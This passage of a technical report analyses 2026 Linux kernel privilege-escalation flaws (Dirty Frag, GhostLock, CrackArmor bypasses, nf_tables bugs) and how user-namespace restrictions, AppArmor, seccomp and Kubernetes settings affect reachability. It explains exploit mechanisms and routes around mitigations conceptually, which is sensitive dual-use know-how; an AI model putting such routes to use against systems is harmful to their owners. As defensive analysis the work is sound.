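Canonical classed these flaws as vulnerabilities, and they received eleven CVE numbers, one for each patch. It had responded differently to the earlier bypasses in 2025, but those gave a user something that Debian allows anyway, while CrackArmor let a user rewrite a security policy that belongs to root. Qualys also used some of the flaws to become root directly, and an attacker who could do that would not need a bug in nf_tables.

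All supported Ubuntu releases had the confused deputy flaw, but the 2014 and 2016 releases lacked the combinations that gave an attacker root. Canonical fixed the kernel and hardened two privileged programs, su and sudo. Ubuntu normally installs security updates within a day, but a new kernel takes effect only after a reboot. Johansen (2026) warned in *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately* that only updating the kernel or disabling AppArmor would fully prevent the privilege escalation. Disabling AppArmor would also remove the namespace restriction.

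The disclosure was slow. The Stack reports that Qualys wrote to Canonical in December 2025 and again in January 2026 with concerns about it. Both companies therefore knew about at least some of the problems for three months before users could install the fixes.

### How to score a bug on Ubuntu

On Ubuntu 22.04 and earlier, and on 23.10, the default settings let an attacker with an ordinary login reach a kernel bug that requires CAP_NET_ADMIN or another capability from a user namespace, as long as the kernel contains the flawed code. Sieber's exploit for CVE-2026-23111 and Manizada's for OVSwrap both worked on 22.04.

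It should also count as reachable on Ubuntu 24.04. Manizada got around the restriction in July 2026, sixteen months after Qualys published its bypasses. Canonical does not regard those bypasses as vulnerabilities it must fix. Administrators who have applied the extra settings may be better protected, but those settings are not the default. 24.04 will receive security updates until May 2029, so this score will matter for some time.

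An exploit copied unchanged from kernelCTF would fail on Ubuntu 24.04 if it needed capabilities in a namespace, because its author had no reason to work around AppArmor's restriction. Counting only the exploits that run as published would therefore give a much lower number for 24.04 than counting the bugs an attacker can reach. The number of reachable bugs is the better guide to risk, since attackers can combine an exploit with a known bypass. The number of exploits that run unchanged is still some indication of how much work attackers have to do.

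Ubuntu 26.04 best fits the score "reachable with an extra bug". Manizada's exploit failed there in the default configuration. CrackArmor provided a suitable extra bug on 25.10 until the March 2026 patches, which came out before 26.04. The score applies only if nothing on the machine weakens the restriction. Canonical warned in 2025 that any installed program with a broad exemption could offer a way around it, so a desktop with many third-party applications may be easier to attack than a plain server. A machine running LXD or Incus should get the same score as 24.04 unless someone has tested it. Ubuntu 26.10 should probably get the same scores as 26.04.

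A bug that needs a user namespace is unreachable only in some cases, such as when the attacker is confined to a program whose AppArmor profile forbids user namespaces, or when the machine's administrator has disabled them entirely. A bug that needs a namespace but no capabilities is still reachable on every Ubuntu release in its default state, because ordinary programs can still create namespaces. The restriction also doesn't stop GhostLock, which needs no namespace, or Dirty Frag's second route on Ubuntu, which avoids the restriction.

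## Dirty Frag and GhostLock: kernel bugs that work where namespaces are restricted

Dirty Frag is a Linux root exploit from May 2026 that combines two similar kernel flaws. One is in IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, mostly for VPNs. An ordinary user needs a user namespace to reach it. The other is in RxRPC, a protocol used by the network filesystem AFS. Users can reach it without a namespace, but many distributions leave out the kernel module that contains it. The exploit worked on Ubuntu, which restricts namespaces but loads the module, and on RHEL 10.1, which lacks the module but allows namespaces. GhostLock, which became public two months later, is in core kernel code, so neither restricting namespaces nor leaving out modules blocks it.

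### Changing a file without permission to write to it

When a program reads a file, Linux keeps a copy of the contents in memory, in the page cache, and uses that copy for later reads. All processes on the machine share this cache, including those in containers. Any user can read some files that only root may change, such as the list of accounts.

To save time, Linux can attach cached file contents to a network packet without copying them. It can also decrypt a packet in place, writing the result over the original data. According to AlmaLinux (2026), the flawed code does this without first making sure that the kernel alone owns the memory, so a user who may only read a file can alter its cached copy. Each flaw changes only four bytes at a time, which is enough to tamper with the list of accounts or with a program that always runs as root. The file on disk doesn't change, and the altered copy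 disappears once the kernel discards it, so someone who examines the disk later may find nothing wrong.

Many kernel exploits have to win a race. Xint points out that exploiting Dirty Cow, a well-known flaw from 2016, required this. Exploiting Dirty Frag doesn't, because the same error occurs every time the kernel handles such a packet. Kim adds in *Dirty Frag* that a failed attempt does not crash the kernel and that the success rate is very high.

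Exploits of this kind can also be easy to move between systems. The 732-byte script for Copy Fail, an earlier flaw with the same effect, runs unchanged on different distributions because it doesn't depend on kernel addresses. By contrast, the published OVSwrap exploit includes data for about 800 kernel builds, according to SecPod.

### Copy Fail, Copy Fail 2 and Dirty Frag

Copy Fail, a flaw in the interface that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code, became public on April 29, 2026. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that the attacker needs only an ordinary account, because nearly all mainstream distributions enable the interface by default. Fedora developers have since proposed restricting the interface. The flaw prompted Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar ones.

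Kim planned to publish Dirty Frag on May 12, after distributions had time to prepare. But the fix for the IPsec flaw appeared in a public kernel repository on May 5, and a researcher, SiCk, used it to write an exploit, which SiCk published on May 7 as "Copy Fail 2: Electric Boogaloo". Kim then released the full account the same day, when most distributions had no patch. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, denied having any access to the private discussions.

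| Name | CVE number | Where the flaw is | Does an ordinary user need a user namespace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | CVE-2026-31431 | Interface to the kernel's encryption code | No |
| Dirty Frag (IPsec flaw), also the target of Copy Fail 2 | CVE-2026-43284 | ESP, the part of IPsec that encrypts packets | Yes |
| Dirty Frag (RxRPC flaw) | CVE-2026-43500 | RxRPC | No |
| Fragnesia | CVE-2026-46300 | ESP carried over TCP | Yes |

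Other sources use these names differently. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) uses "Copy Fail 2" as another name for Dirty Frag as a whole and includes Fragnesia in Dirty Frag. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) uses "Copy Fail 2" for the RxRPC flaw. Ubuntu's *USN-8371-1* (2026) lists four CVE numbers under Dirty Frag and keeps Fragnesia separate. Anyone who counts bugs by name could count the IPsec flaw twice or combine flaws that have different requirements.

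Either of the exploit's two flaws is enough to get root on a system that exposes it, as Red Hat notes in its bug tracker. "Chain" is therefore another misleading word, because in most attacks called chains the attacker needs every flaw. Kim describes the exploit as chaining the two flaws, and a comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center lists chaining as required.

### One restriction on each system, and one way around it

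Kim tested the exploit successfully on six distributions. It tries the IPsec route first where users can create namespaces, and uses the RxRPC route on Ubuntu.

| System | IPsec route | RxRPC route |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Closed by the default AppArmor policy, unless the attacker bypasses it | Open: Ubuntu loads the module |
| RHEL 10.1 | Open | Closed: Red Hat does not ship the module |
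| AlmaLinux 8 | Open | Closed: AlmaLinux does not build the module |
| AlmaLinux 9 and 10 | Open | Closed, unless the administrator has installed an optional package |
| Fedora 44, CentOS Stream 10, openSUSE Tumbleweed | Probably open, since Kim's exploit worked | Not established; most distributions leave out the module |

Each restriction blocked one flaw but left the machine exposed to the other. A security team that assessed only the IPsec flaw could have listed a standard Ubuntu system as safe, and one that assessed only the RxRPC flaw would have correctly found RHEL unaffected by it but missed that RHEL was still exposed to the IPsec flaw.

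The two flaws make a useful natural experiment because they have much the same effect and differ mainly in what an attacker needs to reach them. However, Kim combined them because each works on systems where the other fails. The result therefore shows that a good researcher could find a way around both restrictions, but it is little evidence of how often a bug that needs a namespace can be replaced by one that doesn't.

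The Ubuntu entry is also uncertain. *Root Without a Password*, a personal blog post, reports that Copy Fail 2, which uses only the IPsec route, worked on a fresh Ubuntu 24.04 server. One test on a blog is weak evidence, and the exploit may have used a known bypass or the server may have lacked the restriction. The result is consistent with Manizada's bypass of the restriction on 24.04 that July.

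The right emergency measure depended on which flaws were exploitable on each distribution. Red Hat told customers who rely on IPsec that they could turn off unprivileged user namespaces instead of blocking the IPsec modules. This works on RHEL because both flaws that affect it, the IPsec flaw and Fragnesia, need a namespace. On Ubuntu it would have left the RxRPC flaw exploitable, so Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) told users to block both the IPsec and RxRPC modules.

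Attackers may have used these flaws within days. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a small number of attacks in which someone logged in remotely, ran a program and immediately became root. Microsoft could not tell whether the program used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Android's SELinux policy blocks both, according to a GrapheneOS statement reproduced in Privacy Guides' *Two More Major Linux Vulnerabilities Discovered* (2026).

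### "Needs a user namespace" describes a route

Dirty Frag consists of two bugs, each with its own route, while Copy Fail and the IPsec flaw are closer to one bug with two routes. Kim explains that they share a "sink", the point in the kernel where the unwanted write happens. A program can reach it through the encryption interface with no special privileges, or through IPsec with CAP_NET_ADMIN. Developers fixed the two routes separately, and each has its own CVE number.

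An ordinary user needs a user namespace to trigger the unwanted write only where the encryption interface is unavailable. If someone had found the IPsec route first and recorded that the write "needs a user namespace", that would have been wrong on any machine with the interface enabled. After Copy Fail became public, many administrators followed its discoverers' advice and blocked the interface. The statement would then have become true on their machines, although the code had not changed.

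An attacker who takes over a network service that already has CAP_NET_ADMIN can use the IPsec route without creating a namespace.

The fix for the IPsec flaw accidentally activated the path that Fragnesia uses, according to Kim's analysis, which Solar Designer forwarded to a security mailing list in May 2026. The Fragnesia disclosure, which James (2026) quotes in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, calls it a separate bug in the same area and recommends the same workaround. A machine with the first patch could therefore still be attacked through IPsec, but one that blocked the modules or user namespaces was protected from both flaws.

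An accurate record would include the system, the attacker's starting position, and the fact that the known routes from there require a namespace. An exploit that uses a namespace doesn't rule out a route without one, though a working exploit that avoids namespaces would prove that such a route exists.

### GhostLock: a flaw in ordinary thread locking

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a bug in the Linux code that manages locks between threads. A program with several threads uses locks so that only one thread changes a piece of shared data at a time. If a thread has to wait for a lock, the program can use the futex system call to ask the kernel to put the thread to sleep. With some futex locks, when a high-priority thread is waiting for a lock that a lower-priority thread holds, the kernel temporarily raises the holder's priority so that it releases the lock sooner.

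To do this, the kernel records what each thread is waiting for. The function that clears the record assumed it was running on the thread that had been waiting. In one situation, another thread ran the function while the waiting thread was asleep, so the kernel cleared the wrong thread's record. The sleeping thread kept a pointer to memory that the kernel would soon reuse.

The mistake dates from Linux 2.6.39, released in 2011, and developers fixed it in April 2026. Nebula Security wrote an exploit for it that gave root in 97% of attempts and could also escape from a container. The exploit earned the company $92,337 from kernelCTF. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that it takes about five seconds.

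GhostLock meets the four conditions for reachability almost everywhere:

- The code is in every standard RHEL kernel from version 6 to 10, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), and Nebula describes every major distribution since 2011 as affected.
- It is part of the kernel itself, so there is no module to remove or block.
- Ordinary programs with several threads rely on futex, so a filter that blocked the whole call would break them.
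- The kernel requires no capability.

The last condition is why no namespace policy helps. Debian's old switch, the upstream limit on user namespaces and Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction take effect when a program creates a namespace or tries to use a capability inside one, and an attacker using GhostLock does neither. A seccomp filter could in principle block only the futex operations that deal with priority, but it would protect the machine only from the programs it covered. Solar Designer concluded in July 2026 that there was "no good mitigation" because futex is core functionality.

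Red Hat suggests that machines which don't use these priority locks have "reduced exposure". This offers little protection against an attacker who already has an account, because the attacker's own program can make the calls.

It is easier to make the GhostLock exploit fail than to keep attackers from reaching the bug. Nebula estimated in *Re: Linux: GhostLock* (Vega Agent, 2026) that a kernel option that shifts the position of data in kernel memory at each system call would reduce the exploit's best possible success rate to below 2%. The option makes the bug harder to exploit but no harder to reach. Nebula considered this good enough for a personal computer or server, but noted that a 2% chance might still be worth taking for someone trying to unlock a phone.

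GhostLock may not be the only serious flaw in the futex code. Solar Designer pointed to three other futex bugs from 2026 with the same severity score of 7.8. A researcher had found one of them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At the time, Red Hat thought only one of the three could let an attacker alter data, and it is unclear whether any of them can be used to gain root.

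### How many of the bugs of 2026 need no namespace?

The best available count comes from a September 2026 discussion on the same mailing list. Tan (2026), in *Linux kernel LPEs*, announced a root exploit called ZcopyReaper and listed 20 other bugs with public exploits. To see whether restricting namespaces would have helped, Orgis (2026), in *Re: Linux kernel LPEs*, searched the 21 exploit folders for `unshare`, the system call that programs commonly use to create namespaces, and found it in 17.

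The 21 folders cover 20 bugs, because one bug has separate folders for its Arch and Ubuntu exploits. The exploits for 16 of the 20 bugs contain the call.

This count comes from a quick text search, so it may be too high or too low. In two folders the call appears only in a helper file, so the exploit may never use it. Excluding those two lowers the count from 16 bugs to 14, or 70% of the total. The search would also have missed exploits that create a namespace with a different system call, so some of the four bugs it didn't count may need a namespace too.

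Orgis decided to keep unprivileged network namespaces forbidden on his systems. One of the 17 exploits, which targets RHEL 10, would justify a broader restriction, because blocking only network namespaces might not stop it. Its main file creates a user namespace and then an inter-process communication (IPC) namespace, but no network namespace.

Six of the folders are for Ubuntu's 7.0 kernels, the series that Ubuntu 26.04 uses. Four of those six exploits create a user namespace and then a network namespace. On a standard 26.04 system they would have to get around AppArmor's restriction, and the folder names don't show whether they do or were tested with the restriction turned off. Two other folders are for kernelCTF, which suggests that at least one of Google's targets still allowed user namespaces in 2026.

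ZcopyReaper is one of the four apparent exceptions. Like PinTheft, it needs the RDS network protocol, so it fails on machines without the RDS module. Tan demonstrated it on openSUSE.

In Google's 2023 review of its bounty, 44% of the exploits needed a user namespace. The 70% to 80% from Orgis's search doesn't prove that the share has risen, because most of the earlier exploits attacked io_uring and the new collection is not a random sample. Seven of the folders contain the same helper call, so one team probably wrote many of the exploits and may have kept to parts of the kernel it knew. Still, there is no sign here that attackers have stopped needing namespaces.

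Famous bugs are a poor sample for judging how often exploits need user namespaces. Copy Fail, Bad Epoll and GhostLock, which got much of the attention, work without them. But Fragnesia, CVE-2026-23111, OVSwrap and the IPsec half of Dirty Frag need them. A June flaw in IPv6 packet handling seems to need them too, and AlmaLinux suggested turning off user namespaces as a stopgap.

UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, a list kept for administrators, has nine entries for 2026. It gives the affected subsystem and whether a patch exists, but has no column for namespaces. It also puts Dirty Frag and Fragnesia in one row, even though the RxRPC flaw has different requirements from the others.

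In a much larger review, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Alsawaf (2026) used several of Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published between July 1 and 23, 2026. The models, which cost about $192 to run, narrowed the list to 267 bugs, then 63, then 27, and then tried to refute the remaining findings. Alsawaf, who works on kernels at the Linux vendor CIQ, concluded that none of the 481 was an emergency for Linux users in general.

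The report's final list has nine serious bugs, and it mentions user namespaces as a way to reach only one of them, an IPsec flaw. This doesn't contradict Orgis's count, because most of the nine involve attacks from a network or a virtual machine, or depend on particular hardware. Whether a local user can create namespaces is often irrelevant to such bugs.

### Has AI changed which bugs people find?

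AI has increased the number of reports. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who wrote the kernel's threat model, said that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026, most of them correct. He was also seeing daily cases of different people reporting the same bug, which he had never seen before.

It is harder to say whether the new bugs are less likely to need a namespace. Seven well-documented bugs from 2026 involved AI in some way.

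| Bug | What AI did | Does an ordinary user need a user namespace? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Xint Code, an AI scanner, found it after a researcher suggested where to look | No |
| CVE-2026-43284 (Dirty Frag, IPsec) | Helped in the discovery, according to Rice | Yes |
| CVE-2026-43500 (Dirty Frag, RxRPC) | Helped in the discovery, according to Rice | No |
| GhostLock | Nebula's VEGA found it | No |
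| CVE-2026-43074 (epoll) | Anthropic's Mythos found it | No |
| CVE-2026-53264 (traffic control) | Helped Lee find it and trigger it more reliably | Yes |
| OVSwrap | Helped Manizada with the research | Yes |

The entries for Dirty Frag are based on Rice's *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, which does not separate the two flaws. Four of the seven need no namespace, a much higher share than in Tan's collection, but these are again the bugs that became well known. Tan posted the collection from Nebula, the company that built VEGA, so AI may have contributed to many of those exploits too. Most of the exploits in that collection create namespaces.

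The argument that people are finding different kinds of mistakes is stronger. For years, researchers have searched the kernel with fuzzers, programs that send it huge numbers of unusual requests, while a detector called KASAN checks for memory errors. In 2019 developers removed KASAN's check for the kind of error behind GhostLock because it was hard to implement and seemed to have limited value. Nebula expects AI to expose more of these blind spots. Copy Fail also fits the argument, since it makes the kernel write to valid memory that it should have left alone, and a detector that looks for invalid memory access would not be expected to report it.

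Old, heavily tested code such as futex may have more of these hidden mistakes left than ones that fuzzers catch easily, and every program can reach much of that code. If so, AI would uncover more bugs that need no namespace. But the IPsec half of Dirty Frag is the same kind of logic error as Copy Fail, and an ordinary user can reach it only through a namespace. AI tools that read source code can find such errors in whatever code a person chooses to examine. Xint Code found Copy Fail in about an hour because a researcher, Taeyang Lee, was already interested in how the kernel's encryption code handles cached files.

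## Docker and Kubernetes containers

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with their own view of the files, the network and the other processes on a machine. Containers share the host's kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel from inside one container controls the host and all the other containers. A container's settings determine which kernel interfaces a program inside it can use, and therefore which kernel bugs it can reach. These settings do little against GhostLock, which can escape from a container through ordinary thread locking, but they usually determine whether a program can reach bugs that need a user namespace.

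### Docker's default filter

Docker applies a seccomp filter to each container by default. The filter is an allowlist, so any system call not on the list fails with a permission error. It blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to Docker's documentation. Docker's developers have updated that documentation since Copy Fail became public in April 2026.

The filter blocks `unshare`, which moves a running program into a new namespace, and `setns`, which moves it into an existing one. Programs also use `clone` to start ordinary processes and threads, so the filter rejects only the `clone` calls whose options ask for a new namespace. A newer call, `clone3`, passes its options in memory, where a seccomp filter can't read them, so the filter has to block it entirely.

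Docker also starts containers without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but creating a user namespace needs no privilege, so Docker relies on the seccomp filter to block it. Datadog's *container security fundamentals part 6* shows that the `unshare` command fails in a standard Docker container and succeeds in one with the filter turned off.

Granting a container CAP_SYS_ADMIN makes the default policy allow user namespaces, as Vela noted when explaining the bounty's bonus. The container can then hold CAP_NET_ADMIN inside a user namespace even if nobody granted it that capability.

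Docker's default seccomp filter also blocks access to some bugs that don't require a user namespace. It blocks io_uring, once the most common target in the bounty. It also blocks the sockets that virtual machines use to talk to their hosts, which makes CVE-2024-50264, another bug from the bounty, unreachable. Docker's developers blocked the kernel's encryption interface because of Copy Fail, so an older Docker installation may leave that bug reachable on the same kernel. Claims about Docker's default settings therefore need a version or date, because those settings change.

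### Kubernetes leaves the filter off

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, across many machines called nodes. It starts them using a separate program called a container runtime, usually containerd or CRI-O. These runtimes have default filters similar to Docker's, but Kubernetes doesn't apply them unless configured to.

*KEP-2413* (February 2021), a Kubernetes design proposal, aimed to change this and make clusters secure by default. Because a filter might break some programs that had always run without one, the proposal added an optional setting, `seccompDefault`, to the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node. When an administrator turns it on, a pod that doesn't specify a filter gets the runtime's default instead of none.

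The setting became stable in Kubernetes 1.27, released in April 2023. "Stable" means only that administrators can rely on the setting being available. According to the proposal, "No default profile will be applied unless configured." The Kubernetes 1.34 documentation, from August 2025, still describes pods as running without a filter by default.

A pod's configuration can also specify the default filter, a custom one or none. According to the Kubernetes 1.36 reference, from April 2026, containers marked "privileged" always run without a filter, and default filters can differ between runtimes and between versions of the same runtime. A pod with the default filter may therefore lack Docker's block on the encryption interface.

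A pod's configuration doesn't always show whether the pod has a filter. The kubelet on its node may add one, and administrators can configure CRI-O to apply its default filter to pods that specify nothing. An auditor has to check the nodes too, or inspect the running container.

### Google Kubernetes Engine: Standard and Autopilot

GKE has two modes. In Standard mode, customers make many of the node configuration decisions. In Autopilot mode, Google configures and manages the nodes.

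Autopilot had the default filter switched on for all its nodes by February 2022, according to Vela. Google Cloud's *About seccomp in GKE*, which is undated but current, confirms that Autopilot applies containerd's default filter to every workload and that Standard does not. Google recommends that Standard customers apply it themselves. Autopilot customers can still turn the filter off for a particular workload, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Autopilot security measures*, which covers versions from 2025 onward.

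Google Cloud lists `clone`, `clone3` and `unshare` among the calls the filter blocks, and misleadingly adds that they would fail anyway because containers lack CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Creating a user namespace doesn't require that capability, as Docker's documentation correctly states. A Standard customer who relied on Google's explanation might conclude that the missing capability was enough protection, but a pod without a filter can still create a user namespace if the node allows it. The first exploits the bounty paid for included one for CVE-2022-0185, Google's own example of a bug exploited using `unshare`.

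Greg Castle, a GKE security engineer at Google, reports in *Move-in ready Kubernetes security with GKE Autopilot* that Autopilot's defaults protected clusters against 62% of the container breakout vulnerabilities submitted to the bounty from January 2022 to December 2023. That is higher than the 44% of exploits that needed a user namespace in Google's June 2023 review, perhaps because Autopilot's policies and the filter restrict more than namespaces. The two figures also cover different periods, and the first counts vulnerabilities while the second counts exploits. Castle was promoting the product and gave no breakdown, but 62% is still the best available estimate of how container defaults affect this corpus.

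By the same figure, Autopilot's defaults did not stop the other 38%. The security company Depthfirst argued in 2026 that containers "are no longer a security boundary", according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. In August, Depthfirst had disclosed CVE-2026-80521, a kernel flaw that lets attackers escape from containers, and it later reported that Ubuntu 26.04 still had no patch. It recommends running untrusted programs in microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. MicroVMs can fail too, and Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, has found four vulnerabilities in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

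### One nf_tables bug in four configurations

Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* reports that the public exploit for CVE-2026-23111, the nf_tables bug with the stray exclamation mark, can escape from a container. It works only from some containers, depending on these settings. The table assumes an unpatched kernel with nf_tables available and a program running as root inside the container.

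| Configuration | How the program could get CAP_NET_ADMIN | Is the bug reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| Docker with default settings | It can't: Docker doesn't grant the capability, and the filter blocks new user namespaces | No |
| Kubernetes pod with no filter | By creating a user namespace | Yes, if the node allows it |
| Kubernetes pod with the runtime's default filter | It can't, for the same reasons as in Docker | No |
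| Container granted CAP_NET_ADMIN, with the default filter | It already has the capability | Yes |

A program in an unfiltered pod is in much the same position as a user with an ordinary login on the node. The node's own restrictions still apply, so setting `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0 there would keep the program from reaching the bug.

In the container with CAP_NET_ADMIN, the filter doesn't stop the program from configuring the firewall. The runtime has already created a network namespace for the container, the capability permits firewall changes there, and the filter can't read the messages that make them.

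A published exploit, run unchanged, could fail in this container even though the container can reach the flawed code. Most nf_tables exploits begin by creating a user namespace, and the filter would block that call. A tester might then wrongly record the container as safe.

### CVE-2026-72018: a capability without a namespace

An AI system built by the security company XBOW found CVE-2026-72018 in SMC-D, code that lets virtual machines on an IBM mainframe communicate through shared memory. Few people had examined this code, because for years it could not run on ordinary PCs and servers. Linux later added a software device that imitates the mainframe hardware, which let the code run on any x86 machine.

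The mainframe hardware checks that data stays within its assigned memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) explains that the software version copied data without that check, so a sender could write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory. Cybernews reports that human reviewers had thought the flaw too weak to matter, but XBOW turned a 16-byte write into root access. Its system carried out most steps, from choosing what to examine to developing the exploit. OSV lists kernels from 6.10 as affected, with fixes in 6.12.97, 6.18.40 and 7.1.5.

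According to Cybernews, an attacker needs "system-wide" CAP_NET_ADMIN. A container given this capability in the usual way has it system-wide, because its processes stay in the machine's initial user namespace. The attacker therefore doesn't need to create a user namespace, so blocking `unshare` doesn't stop the attack. The filter probably also allows SMC-D connections, since Docker's documentation mentions blocking only two types of socket, and neither is for SMC.

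If "system-wide" is accurate, creating a user namespace wouldn't help an attacker, because the kernel would reject a capability that applies only inside it. An ordinary user on Debian then couldn't reach the bug even if user namespaces were unrestricted, but a program in a container with CAP_NET_ADMIN could. This relies on Cybernews's wording, because XBOW has withheld the technical details. A corpus that recorded only whether a bug needs a user namespace would group CVE-2026-72018 with GhostLock, which any program can reach. It should also record which capability a bug needs and whether holding that capability only inside a user namespace is enough.

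A fully privileged container has access to all the host's devices and can usually take over the host without a kernel bug. So although Cybernews presents this bug mainly as a danger from privileged containers, it makes more difference to a container that has CAP_NET_ADMIN and few other powers, such as one that sets up a VPN. The owner of such a container may reasonably have thought that the worst it could do was misconfigure a network.

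### Pods inside user namespaces

Kubernetes can also run a pod inside a user namespace if the pod's author sets `hostUsers: false`. The container runtime creates the namespace before the program starts, so the program doesn't have to call `unshare`. Root inside the pod has an unprivileged user ID on the node, and each of these pods gets a different range of IDs.

Contributors first proposed user namespaces for Kubernetes pods in 2016. The feature has been on by default since version 1.33 in April 2025, and Kubernetes (2026) declared it stable in version 1.36 the following April. Pods can now request a user namespace, but a pod that doesn't request one still runs in the host's. In practice the feature needs Linux 6.3 or later and a recent container runtime, and pods that use it can't mount NFS network drives, according to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*.

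The maintainers mainly argue that a program should not have root's powers on the host in the first place. Kubernetes (2025) compares the alternative, adding filters and restrictions around a real root process, to playing whack-a-mole with all the ways root can escape. A program that breaks out of a pod with its own user namespace runs on the host as an unprivileged user and can do little to the host's files or to other pods. The maintainers demonstrated this with two earlier vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-21626 (a flaw in a container runtime) and CVE-2022-0492 (a missing permission check in the kernel). Being real root helped the attacker in both cases, so they are good examples of what the feature prevents, but neither is a memory error in code like nf_tables.

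The feature also makes it easier to justify giving a pod more capabilities. The 2026 announcement says CAP_NET_ADMIN inside such a pod grants power over the container's own resources "without affecting the host". That is true of firewall rules and network settings, but an attacker who exploits a memory error in nf_tables can still take over the host, whatever user ID the pod has. The maintainers acknowledged in 2025 that the protections apply "modulo bugs, of course".

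Kubernetes' Baseline security policy allows pods to add only certain capabilities. *KEP-127* (2021), the design document for user namespaces in Kubernetes, proposes lifting that limit for pods with their own user namespaces. *KEP-127* argues that this weakens security little, because a Baseline pod may have no seccomp filter, and a pod without one can already create a user namespace and get every capability inside it.

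The argument is sound for pods without a filter. But a pod with the default filter can't create a user namespace, so granting it CAP_NET_ADMIN lets it reach kernel code that it couldn't reach before. The relaxed rule therefore adds the most risk to clusters that followed Kubernetes' advice and turned on the filter. The rule may not apply in practice, because the current documentation lists the checks that Kubernetes relaxes for these pods, and the limit on added capabilities isn't among them.

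Edera criticizes the 2026 announcement for conflating what a compromised program can do as root on the host with what it can reach in the kernel. In Edera's view, user namespaces help with the first problem and may make the second worse. The distinction is useful, but Edera's argument assumes a program that creates its own user namespace and receives every capability. When the runtime creates the namespace for a pod, the program gets only the capabilities that the pod's configuration allows.

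| Pod with the default filter | nf_tables bug such as CVE-2026-23111 | Bug that needs system-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN |
|---|---|---|
| No added capabilities, with or without its own user namespace | Not reachable | Not reachable |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN in the host's user namespace | Reachable | Reachable |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN in the pod's own user namespace | Reachable | Not reachable |

Moving a pod that already needs CAP_NET_ADMIN into its own user namespace improves security, because it probably puts CVE-2026-72018 out of reach and limits the damage from mistakes in the container's setup. A pod that needs no extra capabilities also benefits, as long as it keeps its filter. The risk is that administrators will start granting CAP_NET_ADMIN to pods that used to run without it. Leadbeater made a similar distinction in 2023, arguing that CAP_NET_ADMIN inside a user namespace exposes a lot of code, but that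 running an unprivileged program in a user namespace can be worthwhile hardening if the program can't create more user namespaces.

Kubernetes 1.36 normally doesn't let a pod that uses the node's own network have its own user namespace, but *KEP-5607* sets out a way to combine the two. The node's network belongs to the initial user namespace, so CAP_NET_ADMIN in the pod's namespace would not let the pod change the node's firewall. The default filter would also stop the pod from creating another network in which to try the nf_tables attack.

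In September 2026, Kubernetes (2026) announced that "rootless mode" had reached beta in version 1.37. It runs the kubelet, the container runtime and the other node software in a user namespace, without root's powers on the host. Administrators can combine it with `hostUsers: false`, which gives a pod its own user namespace but on its own leaves the node software running as root.

### How many clusters run without a filter?

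No published survey appears to measure how many Kubernetes clusters run without a seccomp filter or how many containers have CAP_NET_ADMIN. This is a serious gap, because a seccomp filter prevents a pod from reaching nf_tables bugs that it could otherwise reach.

The closest figures come from Fairwinds, a Kubernetes services company. Its *2023 benchmark report the state of kubernetes workload security* found that 42% of organizations protected most of their workloads against privilege escalation in 2021, but only 10% in 2022. The setting it measured stops a program from gaining extra privileges, for example by launching another program that runs as root. It doesn't stop a program from creating a user namespace, so an organization could do well on this measure and still leave nf_tables exposed. The drop is steep for a single year and may partly reflect a change in which organizations Fairwinds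 studied.

Fairwinds' next benchmark used 2023 data from more than 330,000 workloads at hundreds of organizations. Fairwinds' *k8s benchmark report kubernetes workloads secure* says that few workloads need the Linux capabilities they receive by default. A count of workloads with added capabilities would be more useful here, particularly if it separated CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_SYS_ADMIN from the less powerful ones.

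Without a survey of how many pods run unfiltered, defaults are the best guide. Fairwinds' results suggest that many organizations don't change optional security settings, and the Kubernetes seccomp filter is optional. GKE Standard leaves it off by default, and AWS's *Apply a Seccomp profile to containers*, an older guide to Amazon's Kubernetes service, also describes containers as running unfiltered by default. Unfiltered pods are probably common, perhaps the majority outside services such as Autopilot. Autopilot may be reducing their share, since Castle describes it as the default choice for new GKE clusters, but Google hasn't published how many customers keep that default.

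## Android: what an installed app can reach

Android phones run the Linux kernel, but an installed app can reach much less of it than an ordinary account on a Linux computer can. Most of the bugs that need a user namespace on desktops appear to be out of an app's reach. GhostLock, which needs no namespace, works from an app. Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw also works from an app, even though it needs a namespace on desktops. The best measurements come from a November 2026 study in which an AI agent tried to turn public kernel patches into Android exploits.

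### User IDs, SELinux and seccomp

*OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes three mechanisms that limit what an app can do. Android gives each app its own user ID, so ordinary file permissions keep it out of many files and devices. SELinux places every third-party app in a domain called `untrusted_app`, whose policy determines which device files, sockets and file paths the app may use. A seccomp filter rejects some system calls.

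Android uses SELinux to confine every app, whereas ordinary logins on Fedora and RHEL run almost unrestricted by it. Android's policy sets permissions by socket type, so it can allow an app to open an internet connection but block the sockets that configure the firewall. It can also allow an app to open a driver's device file but use only certain ioctl commands on it.

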